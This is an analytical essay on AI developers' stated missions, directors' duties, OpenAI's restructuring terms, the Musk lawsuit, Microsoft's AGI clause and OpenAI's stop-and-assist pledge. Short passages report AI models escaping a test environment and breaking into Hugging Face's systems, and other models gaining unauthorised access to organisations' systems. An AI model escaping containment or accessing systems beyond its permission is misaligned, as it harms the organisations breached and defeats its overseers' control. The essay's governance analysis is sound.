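| 2020 | Same phrase | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | Makes OpenAI the builder |
| 2022–23 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | Adds "safely" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Drops "build", "safely" and a clause about not needing a financial return |

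The 2021 change to OpenAI's mission matters more for an agreement to slow down than the loss of "safely", which attracted the most attention. Until 2021, OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI. From 2021 to 2023, its stated mission was to build general-purpose AI itself. Throughout those years, its public Charter stated a different mission, which another developer could fulfil. The wording continued to vary afterwards. *Who's Involved*, Aguirre's undated list of AGI developers, which names models from early 2025, quotes recent OpenAI documents that give its mission as building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity".

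In the wordings Gioino quotes, "safely" appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, though she reports that it was in every filing before the one for 2024. Earlier filings referred to "safe AI technology" instead, so the 2024 version is still the first that doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed this, wrote that OpenAI was putting profits above safety and that its boards would now be hard to hold accountable for it. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal" and that it planned to achieve the mission mainly by attempting to build safe AGI.

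Ebrahim's argument about accountability seems stronger than his argument about motives. The 2024 sentence had been in the Charter since 2018, so its appearance on a tax form is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had come to want. But critics can hold a board to its mission more easily when the mission includes safety.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, keeps the mission sentence from OpenAI's Charter but replaces most of the text around it. The five new principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. AGI appears twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, though the new document is more than twice as long. It omits the Charter's promise to stop competing and its statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

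Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) came to a similar view. In a post on his personal blog that month, which Desmarais quotes, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. His description of AGI comes close to an admission that *b* can be large, and he is well placed to know.

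But counting mentions is a crude test of what a company intends. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI had three main goals: to create an AI system that can do AI research by itself, to speed up economic growth, and to provide every person in the world with "a personal AGI". The third goal requires someone to build AGI, and Altman and Pachocki almost certainly expect OpenAI to do it. A better explanation for the fewer mentions is that OpenAI had already stopped treating AGI as a single event. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, noted in a review of late 2025 that the company had come to see AGI as continuous progress.

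Both 2026 documents leave room for a slowdown. In the principles, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. The Charter, which includes a promise to help a rival, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman's principles neither mention the Charter nor give a position on helping a rival.

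### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to its page *Finding humour in AI*. This commits the lab to building AI, but not to any particular level of ability. The lab's main page about itself mentions AGI only as something that AI may "ultimately" lead to. The same page describes DeepMind's start in 2010 as an attempt at "building general AI systems", and Aguirre quotes Hassabis as saying that research into general AI was part of the agreement when DeepMind was sold. DeepMind's safety team also published a long report on AGI safety in April 2025. AGI has clearly been on the lab's agenda from the beginning, although the mission sentence doesn't mention it.

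Anthropic avoids the term too. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It also says that the company aims to build frontier systems and that its mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions". This purpose commits Anthropic to developing advanced AI, but not to reaching AGI, doing so quickly or being first.

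Elsewhere Anthropic's wording is closer to describing an outcome. *Shape how AI meets the world*, a page for job applicants, says staff work to "make sure powerful AI goes well for everyone". According to Aguirre, Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" for what many people would call AGI. If so, the recruitment page expresses much the same aim as OpenAI's mission sentence. *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, Anthropic's front page in autumn 2026, put the emphasis back on building: "we build AI to serve humanity's long-term well-being". That page still linked to *Core views on AI safety*, which contains the passage on halting AI progress.

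xAI is the clearest case of a lab that has dropped AGI from its mission. When Elon Musk introduced the company in July 2023, the plan was "to build a good AGI" whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe, as Fortune (2023) reported. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors filed on 1 June, the combined company's mission is to make life multiplanetary, "to understand the true nature of the universe", and to spread consciousness to the stars. The universe has survived the change, but AGI has not. The mission on SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, the AI business's own page, is more modest still: "to build AI tools that assist researchers".

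The new wording seems to have made little difference to the effort, judging by SpaceX's accounts. The AI business had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025, more than three times that of the rocket business. In the first quarter of 2026 the figure was $7.7 billion, more than seven times that of the rocket business. A company can spend billions on frontier AI without AGI in its mission, and an agreement that applied only to labs with a declared AGI mission would leave this one out.

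### Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Meta, Microsoft and a smaller company called Safe Superintelligence have gone past AGI and promise superintelligence.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's vision is to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he called Meta the company "primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone". The commitment to build is explicit, although a chief executive's letter is less formal than a charter, and Zuckerberg describes the mission Meta has had since its founding more loosely, as putting power in people's hands.

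In the 2026 letter, Zuckerberg also argues that it matters who builds superintelligence. He says most other labs make AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, power will shift from individuals to large institutions. On this view a rival's success is worse than Meta's even if the rival's AI is perfectly safe, which gives Meta a high *b*. The letter would also be hard to reconcile with an agreement on pace. Zuckerberg writes that a policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He also considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, which is what a lab would do if it held back a new model for safety research. However, he thinks labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if AI systems that improve themselves showed signs of harmful behaviour.

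Microsoft is a newcomer because its deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research until 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The deal also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Microsoft accepted these terms for commercial reasons, not to make AI safer, but the deal is an example of a contract that kept a very large company out of AGI research and used compute as the test.

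When the restriction ended, Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that stays controllable and serves humanity. The team's mission is to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". *Mustafa Suleyman Outlines Microsoft's Vision for Human-Centered Superintelligence* (Allen, 2025) also quotes a description of this AI as "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". An agreed limit on capability would fit that description more easily than Zuckerberg's letter, although the aim of building the "most capable" systems counts against this.

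Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, has the simplest mission. As of August 2025, the company stated on its website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety always stayed ahead. Taken literally, this would require the company to slow down if safety fell behind. But it has no other product to work on in the meantime, and it would have to judge for itself whether safety was ahead.

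### Chinese developers

On Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to mean it. In 2026 Liang told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that the company would not chase short-term revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) gives a similar account, but it relies on another outlet's report of a circulated transcript. A lab with these priorities would lose less revenue by slowing down than most of its rivals would, but it would be delaying its own mission.

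The evidence for other Chinese developers is thinner. Aguirre relies on a newspaper report that Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was developing video-generation technology "as a pathway to achieving artificial general intelligence". Aguirre also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who was confident that better models and more computing power would bring the company "closer to achieving AGI". Both companies evidently want AGI, but a research plan and an expression of confidence are weaker commitments than DeepSeek's description of itself. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it did not yet have an explicit strategy for existential risk from AGI but was developing one.

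### Surveys of AGI projects

Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) identified 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. Baum searched academic publications, conference proceedings, existing lists of projects and the web, and classified each project's goals from what it had published. Most companies said they wanted to benefit humanity, while most academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge. Baum took this partial agreement on goals as a reason to think the projects could cooperate on safety, which few of them were working on at the time. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum identified 72 active projects in 37 countries.

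Aguirre's later list contains nine companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence. Baum and colleagues tried to find every project, including small academic ones, whereas Aguirre lists companies that have "explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence", so the shorter list does not mean that most AGI projects had closed. Aguirre also includes Anthropic while conceding that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build "powerful AI", so the list is broader than that description. Microsoft is not on the list but would now belong there.

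### How many labs are committed to building AGI

The table uses each developer's most recent mission statement, or the nearest equivalent, and sorts it by its wording alone.

| Developer | Document | Wording | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief executive's letter, August 2026 | "building personal superintelligence for everyone" | Building |
| Microsoft AI | Announcement by Suleyman, November 2025 | "committed to building" humanist superintelligence | Building |
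| Safe Superintelligence | Website, August 2025 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Building |
| DeepSeek | Hugging Face profile, undated | "dedicated to making AGI a reality" | Building |
| Zhipu | Newspaper report quoted by Aguirre, undated | "a pathway to achieving artificial general intelligence" | Building, on second-hand evidence |
| OpenAI | Principles by Altman, April 2026 | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | Outcome |
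| Google DeepMind | Website, undated | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Names neither |
| Anthropic | Corporate purpose on website, undated | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Names neither |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | Prospectus, June 2026 | "to understand the true nature of the universe" | Names neither |

Five of the nine developers have missions that commit them to building AGI or superintelligence, but most of them are not leaders in the field. Of the three labs clearly at the frontier, OpenAI has a mission to achieve an outcome rather than to build AGI, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have missions that mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. Meta and xAI are close behind. Among the frontier three and these two, only Meta has a mission whose wording commits it to building either.

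This probably understates how determined the leading labs are. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would move it into the building group, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say that they build AI, though they don't call it AGI. None of the five is committed only to an outcome, which would mean being content to build nothing itself. The labs that promise a good outcome also don't explain how they would bring it about. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind regularly updated their research and plans, but it found no explicit strategy at any of them for ensuring that AGI stays aligned or under control.

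Even so, the wording leaves the leading labs more freedom than their reputation suggests. Most of these statements would allow a lab to build more slowly, since they set no date and do not require it to be first. They are harder to reconcile with letting someone else build AGI. Only OpenAI has written that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. That statement is in its 2018 Charter, which Altman's newer principles do not mention.

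## How a mission to build AGI binds a lab, and how it does not

A mission could keep a lab building AGI in several ways. Regulators or donors might enforce it in court, contracts might reward the lab for reaching AGI, and staff or investors might leave if the lab slowed down. Its leaders might also believe that they can do good only if the lab stays at the frontier. For the leading labs, legal enforcement of the mission seems to be one of the weakest of these constraints.

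### Directors' duties

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to ordinary companies, whose published missions create no comparable duty.

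Directors have wide discretion in striking this balance. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board would almost certainly pass this test whether it moved a third of the lab's computing power into safety research or refused to.

Few people could challenge either decision. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, and only holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. A stockholder would therefore have needed about $10 billion of shares to sue. If a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.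 That would let many more stockholders sue, though probably more often over lost profits than over a lack of caution.

OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The directors of a nonprofit have no stockholders to consider and must further its mission, so the mission's wording matters more. OpenAI's legal purpose is the outcome named in the Charter, so the board could stop building AGI, and might have to if it concluded that continuing would do more harm than good. If the legal purpose were to build AGI, a director who voted to stop might be acting against it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI.

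### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

Not For Private Gain later recounted that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to become a typical public benefit corporation, alongside a separate nonprofit that would do philanthropy and have no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had a say in the proposal because they supervise charities in their states. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

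OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to. But after the two attorneys general intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general accepted the new structure in October 2025, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

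The nonprofit appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. Both bodies have the same mission, and the operating company must publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles for carrying it out. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the operating company's board.

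The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues would support an agreement to slow down. Suppose OpenAI promised its rivals to hold back a model for six months, at a cost of several billion dollars in revenue. If the delay counts as a safety issue, the directors are not allowed to weigh the lost revenue, and an investor would have little basis to sue.

But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, as Not For Private Gain points out. The company could treat the division of computing power between safety and capabilities as an ordinary business decision, and the directors would then have to weigh profits again. The committee's power is also clearest over releases. It reviews safety practices in model development too, but an agreement to move research effort would mostly affect a lab's work long before any release.

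The terms make OpenAI's legal mission harder to change than the versions on its website and tax forms. The operating company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its mission, and the nonprofit must notify Bonta's office 21 days before it consents. If they disagree about the terms, either can go to a court in San Francisco. This gives California time to object but not a veto. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

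Critics doubt that the nonprofit uses the control it has. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Since then, Kolter has testified that his committee formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, that it caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody pushed back. This is evidence against Weissman's view, but the public doesn't know how long the delays lasted or what prompted them.

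In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments. It rated 13 as met or presumably met, three as potentially broken, and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Not For Private Gain had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so its 13 favourable ratings carry some weight.

One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule about considering only the mission. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". That was a bad decision in hindsight, but it does not show that directors put profit first. Outsiders don't know whether the directors or the safety committee heard about the problem in time.

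The critics' concern about capacity seems better supported. They found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company, and by September Kolter was still the only director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The others sit on both boards, so they have to supervise themselves. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the operating company was the part that "ensures safety".

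### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce the mission himself. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. He asked the court to remove them from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft, which he also sued, might have owed OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

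After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (The Decoder, 2026).

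Even without the time limit, Musk might have had no trust to enforce. OpenAI's side argued that his donations came without conditions and so created no charitable trust. If that is right, most donors to a lab would be in the same position, and enforcement would depend almost entirely on the attorneys general. The time limit is also a problem for donors, because companies tend to drift from a mission gradually, and a donor who waits to be sure may miss the deadline to sue.

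Musk's complaint was about money and control, and he did not ask the court to make OpenAI build AGI faster. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a board that slowed down would face legal trouble. The text of the mission and the attorneys general's terms suggest it would not.

### Contracts about AGI

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once gave AGI a legal meaning. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" and use the income to pay for research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. The clause was meant to prevent a commercial partner from controlling AGI.

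This required a definition of AGI, and the companies reportedly adopted a financial one in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A very profitable coding tool might meet that test without matching people at most intellectual work. A lab could also build a system that did match people but keep it for research, and it might then be hard to show that the system could earn that much.

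The contract was originally meant to bar Microsoft from AGI research until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. By 2025 Microsoft wanted changes to the contract. To get them, it withheld the approval OpenAI needed for its restructuring.

Under the revised agreement of October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft still had to keep the models within certain compute thresholds. The companies set these far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time, so they restricted very little in practice.

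Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a financial reason to reach AGI, because it had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In the two-lab game, a reward like this would add to the bonus *b*. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run until 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. If so, the two companies have removed one incentive to hurry, although they presented the change as a way to simplify their partnership, not as a safety measure.

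Only OpenAI could enforce the ban on Microsoft's AGI research, and it gave up the ban when it needed something else from Microsoft. Labs that signed a private agreement to slow down could release each other in the same way, and the public would have no right to object.

DeepMind's founders tried to control AGI by contract even earlier. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind use Google's money and computers "without losing control", according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine. The two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. 9to5Google, a technology site that summarised the magazine's reporting, wrote that the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". DeepMind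 reportedly turned down higher offers in order to get such a board, and was still working on its membership three years later, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

The founders later spent years seeking more independence and reportedly suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, citing the money it had invested. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Google has not published the ethics agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it still applies.

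Both sets of contracts settled who would control AGI or profit from it. Neither specified how fast OpenAI or DeepMind should build it, so an agreement to slow down would not have breached the publicly known terms.

### Staff and investors

In November 2023, events at OpenAI showed that a nonprofit board can have great legal power over a company, but that this power may achieve little without the support of the staff. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and investors had no vote. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, board members had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

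This was a defensible reading of the mission. If the purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, closing a company that had become dangerous could serve it. The employees read the mission very differently and accused the board of not caring about it. The board backed down, and Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

The episode is weaker evidence about slowing down than it may appear. The board cited Altman's lack of candour, not the pace of research, and some employees may have signed out of loyalty to him. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Still, a board that wanted to stop building AGI would probably meet at least as much resistance, because stopping would threaten both employees' work and the value of their shares. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, closing OpenAI might only have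 changed where they built their models.

The 2026 employee petition and Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruits suggest that staff do not always push a lab to go faster. An agreement among several labs would also weaken employees' threats to leave, since an engineer who wanted to work at full speed would have fewer places to go.

A lab can also lose its leaders' intentions when they leave. Hassabis had spoken in favour of a pause if every competitor joined, but he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Taking over the job did not commit his successor to the same position.

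Investors bind a lab more steadily than its mission does. By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public. Microsoft then invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI could use that capacity for safety research instead of larger models, but it would still have to pay for the services, and investors are unlikely to keep funding it for long if it has no new products to sell. Even OpenAI's nonprofit has a financial interest in speed, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and will fund its charitable work.

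Some investors care about AGI as well as the return. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Peter Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised early on, and worried that the "Singularity", the point at which machines surpass people, would take too long to arrive. The early investors earned a return of 5,000% when Google bought the company. Most investors in today's labs have put in far larger sums, and probably few of them would accept a lower return for the sake of speed or safety.

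### The argument for staying at the frontier

Leaders who worry about AGI usually justify building it by arguing, as OpenAI does in its Charter, that a careful lab has to be at the frontier. They argue that somebody will build AGI in any case, and that the leading labs will have the most influence over how safely it happens, because they set an example for the industry, governments listen to them, and they have the models that safety researchers need to study. They also argue that if a careful lab dropped out, a less careful one would take its place.

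Each part of this has some truth, but outside organisations also have influence. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, although neither builds frontier models. They depended on OpenAI for information, though, which suggests that outsiders need access to a frontier lab more than they need to be one.

A lab's claim to be more careful than the alternative is harder to assess, because every lab can make it. If several labs join the race for this reason, each adds a competitor to the race it meant to make safer. Extra labs made the race much more intense in Gan's model, so a careful newcomer there would have to improve its rivals' behaviour a great deal to make up for joining.

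Even if the argument is right, it allows for labs slowing down together, because being at the frontier depends on a lab's position relative to the others. If the leading labs all train their next models six months later, each is as close to the front as it would have been, and has six more months to study its current models. The argument is a reason against slowing down alone, and against any agreement that a capable developer refuses to join. A lab that accepts the argument would also be reluctant to stop building and help a rival, since it would lose the position from which it hoped to have influence.

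*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post on an online forum, called it a very bad idea to build AGI without knowing how to control it, but accepted that particular circumstances, such as a less careful rival or competition from China, could make it more reasonable. It proposed that labs tell the public and policymakers that they are building AGI, that this could cause human extinction, and which circumstances justify building it. It also proposed that labs name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would lead them to strongly consider stopping.

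One commenter objected that a lab would lose business by being candid. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill more than a billion people while Meta dismissed such fears, corporate customers might prefer Meta. Another replied that Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI ending civilisation at around 25%, apparently without significant losses for Anthropic. A third suggested that labs publish their statements at the same time, so that none would be at a disadvantage for going first, but noted that this might raise antitrust issues. There was also some doubt that labs really wished they didn't have to build AGI.

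Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI, but not what would make it stop. A rival would most need to know the latter. If a lab named the developments that would make it stop, its competitors would have something to check, and the lab would find it more embarrassing to keep building after those developments had occurred. Anthropic's statement about when it might be right to halt AI progress is a step in this direction, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough.

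### Whether the mission is the obstacle

Microsoft is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Nine days after Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft was free to pursue AGI, Suleyman introduced its superintelligence team. He told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, that the old cap on model size had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale, and that his unit had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. The mission to build superintelligence therefore seems to have come from Microsoft's wish to build its own frontier models.

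Suleyman also wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but he told Goldman and Kahn that developers "should be going as fast as possible" as long as AI did no harm. A company can reject the idea of a race and still compete in it, just as SpaceX competes without mentioning AGI in its mission.

Research on other industries also suggests that statements of purpose alone rarely have much effect. In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large US companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said they had not sought board approval. Chief executives who expected the statement to change how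 their companies worked would probably have consulted their boards.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), by the same researchers, examined the governance documents of more than 100 of these companies. Shareholders had submitted over 40 proposals about putting the statement into practice, and none of the companies accepted that it required any changes. This is fairly strong evidence that the signatories did not feel bound by the statement, though it doesn't measure how they treated their workers or customers.

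*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found no relationship between the values that S&P 500 companies proclaimed on their websites and how well the companies performed. Companies did perform better when employees saw their managers as trustworthy and ethical. Publicly traded companies were less able to sustain this integrity, which is a reason for some concern about labs that plan to sell shares to the public.

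None of these studies covered AI labs, and OpenAI's mission has legal backing that the Business Roundtable's statement lacked. A lab's mission may also matter more to its staff than a typical company's does, because many of them could earn a good living elsewhere. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) gives some reason to take staff beliefs seriously. The study used about 500,000 survey responses from workers at US companies to measure how strongly employees felt that their work had a purpose. A strong sense of purpose alone did not predict financial results, but companies did better financially in later years when their employees also thought that management was clear about its direction. The effect came from middle managers and professional staff, not from senior executives.

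This finding is a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than safety. But if a company's purpose takes effect through its professional staff, a mission to build AGI would be hardest to set aside at a lab whose researchers believe in it, regardless of what the lab's founding certificate allows. Before such a lab signed an agreement to slow down, its leaders would have to persuade those researchers that building AGI later, or helping someone else build it safely, still counts as success.

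## Promises that depend on what rivals do

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project if that project came close to AGI first. This stop-and-assist clause is a conditional commitment, because OpenAI has to act only if a rival reaches a certain point. Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down if its rivals did. Both companies have also left themselves room to accept more risk if their rivals are careless.

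### How the stop-and-assist clause would work

The clause applies to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI did not define either term or explain whose values the project should share. A "project" could be a company, a university laboratory or a government programme.

The project has to come close to building AGI "before we do", so it must be ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it did not commit to this figure and left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

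Those agreements would have to settle what assisting involves. OpenAI could lend the other project its researchers, give it computing power or share unpublished methods. It might have to stop training frontier models but still be allowed to sell its existing ones, or it might have to leave the market. The rival would also have to consent, and a company that expected to win might not want a competitor's engineers in its offices.

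OpenAI named no one to judge whether the rival was careful enough, close enough to AGI and ahead, so OpenAI would decide this itself unless an agreement appointed someone else. It also set no date for checking, so it could go years without doing so and still not break its promise.

### Whether Anthropic has met the trigger

Anthropic is the most plausible candidate. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). They warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, but stressed that it could not yet do so.

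Altman's own forecast suggests that the trigger is getting closer. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes his prediction that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. By January 2027, that prediction would imply a better-than-even chance that somebody builds AGI within two years.

But the clause concerns one project's chances. Suppose three labs each have a 30% chance of being first. There is then a 90% chance that one of them succeeds, yet none has a better-than-even chance of being first. If "success" means building AGI whether or not another lab does it first, all three could have chances above 50%, and the question becomes which of them is ahead.

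OpenAI would probably answer that it is itself ahead. It could also dispute that Anthropic is safety-conscious, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and Anthropic's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second point would be awkward for OpenAI, because its own models did the same in an incident that Not For Private Gain (2026) called "arguably the most serious" of its kind.

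In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the clause and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out, but did not claim that any rival had triggered it. By late 2026, a reasonable person could think that Anthropic was close enough to AGI to qualify. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its word, because OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies.

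### Whether the promise still stands

Altman's April 2026 principles omitted the promise, and Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expected periods of cooperation with other AGI developers. These are closer to a joint pause, after which OpenAI would carry on, whereas under the Charter it would give up the race and help another developer win.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain why this one was missing. The reason may be his first principle, to resist the concentration of power. If every lab stopped competing and helped the leader, a single organisation might control AGI. That is a serious objection to the clause, but it applied just as much in 2018, when OpenAI promised in the same Charter not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power".

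Altman could not cancel the Charter by leaving it out of a new document, because it is part of the restructuring terms OpenAI agreed with the Delaware Department of Justice and the California Attorney General. The California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

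Not For Private Gain points out that the clause in OpenAI's Charter isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The clause remains mostly as a statement of principle, and a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would probably have no right to demand it. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI openly renounced the Charter, but they would struggle to prove that the company had underestimated a rival's chances.

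### Anthropic's offer to pause

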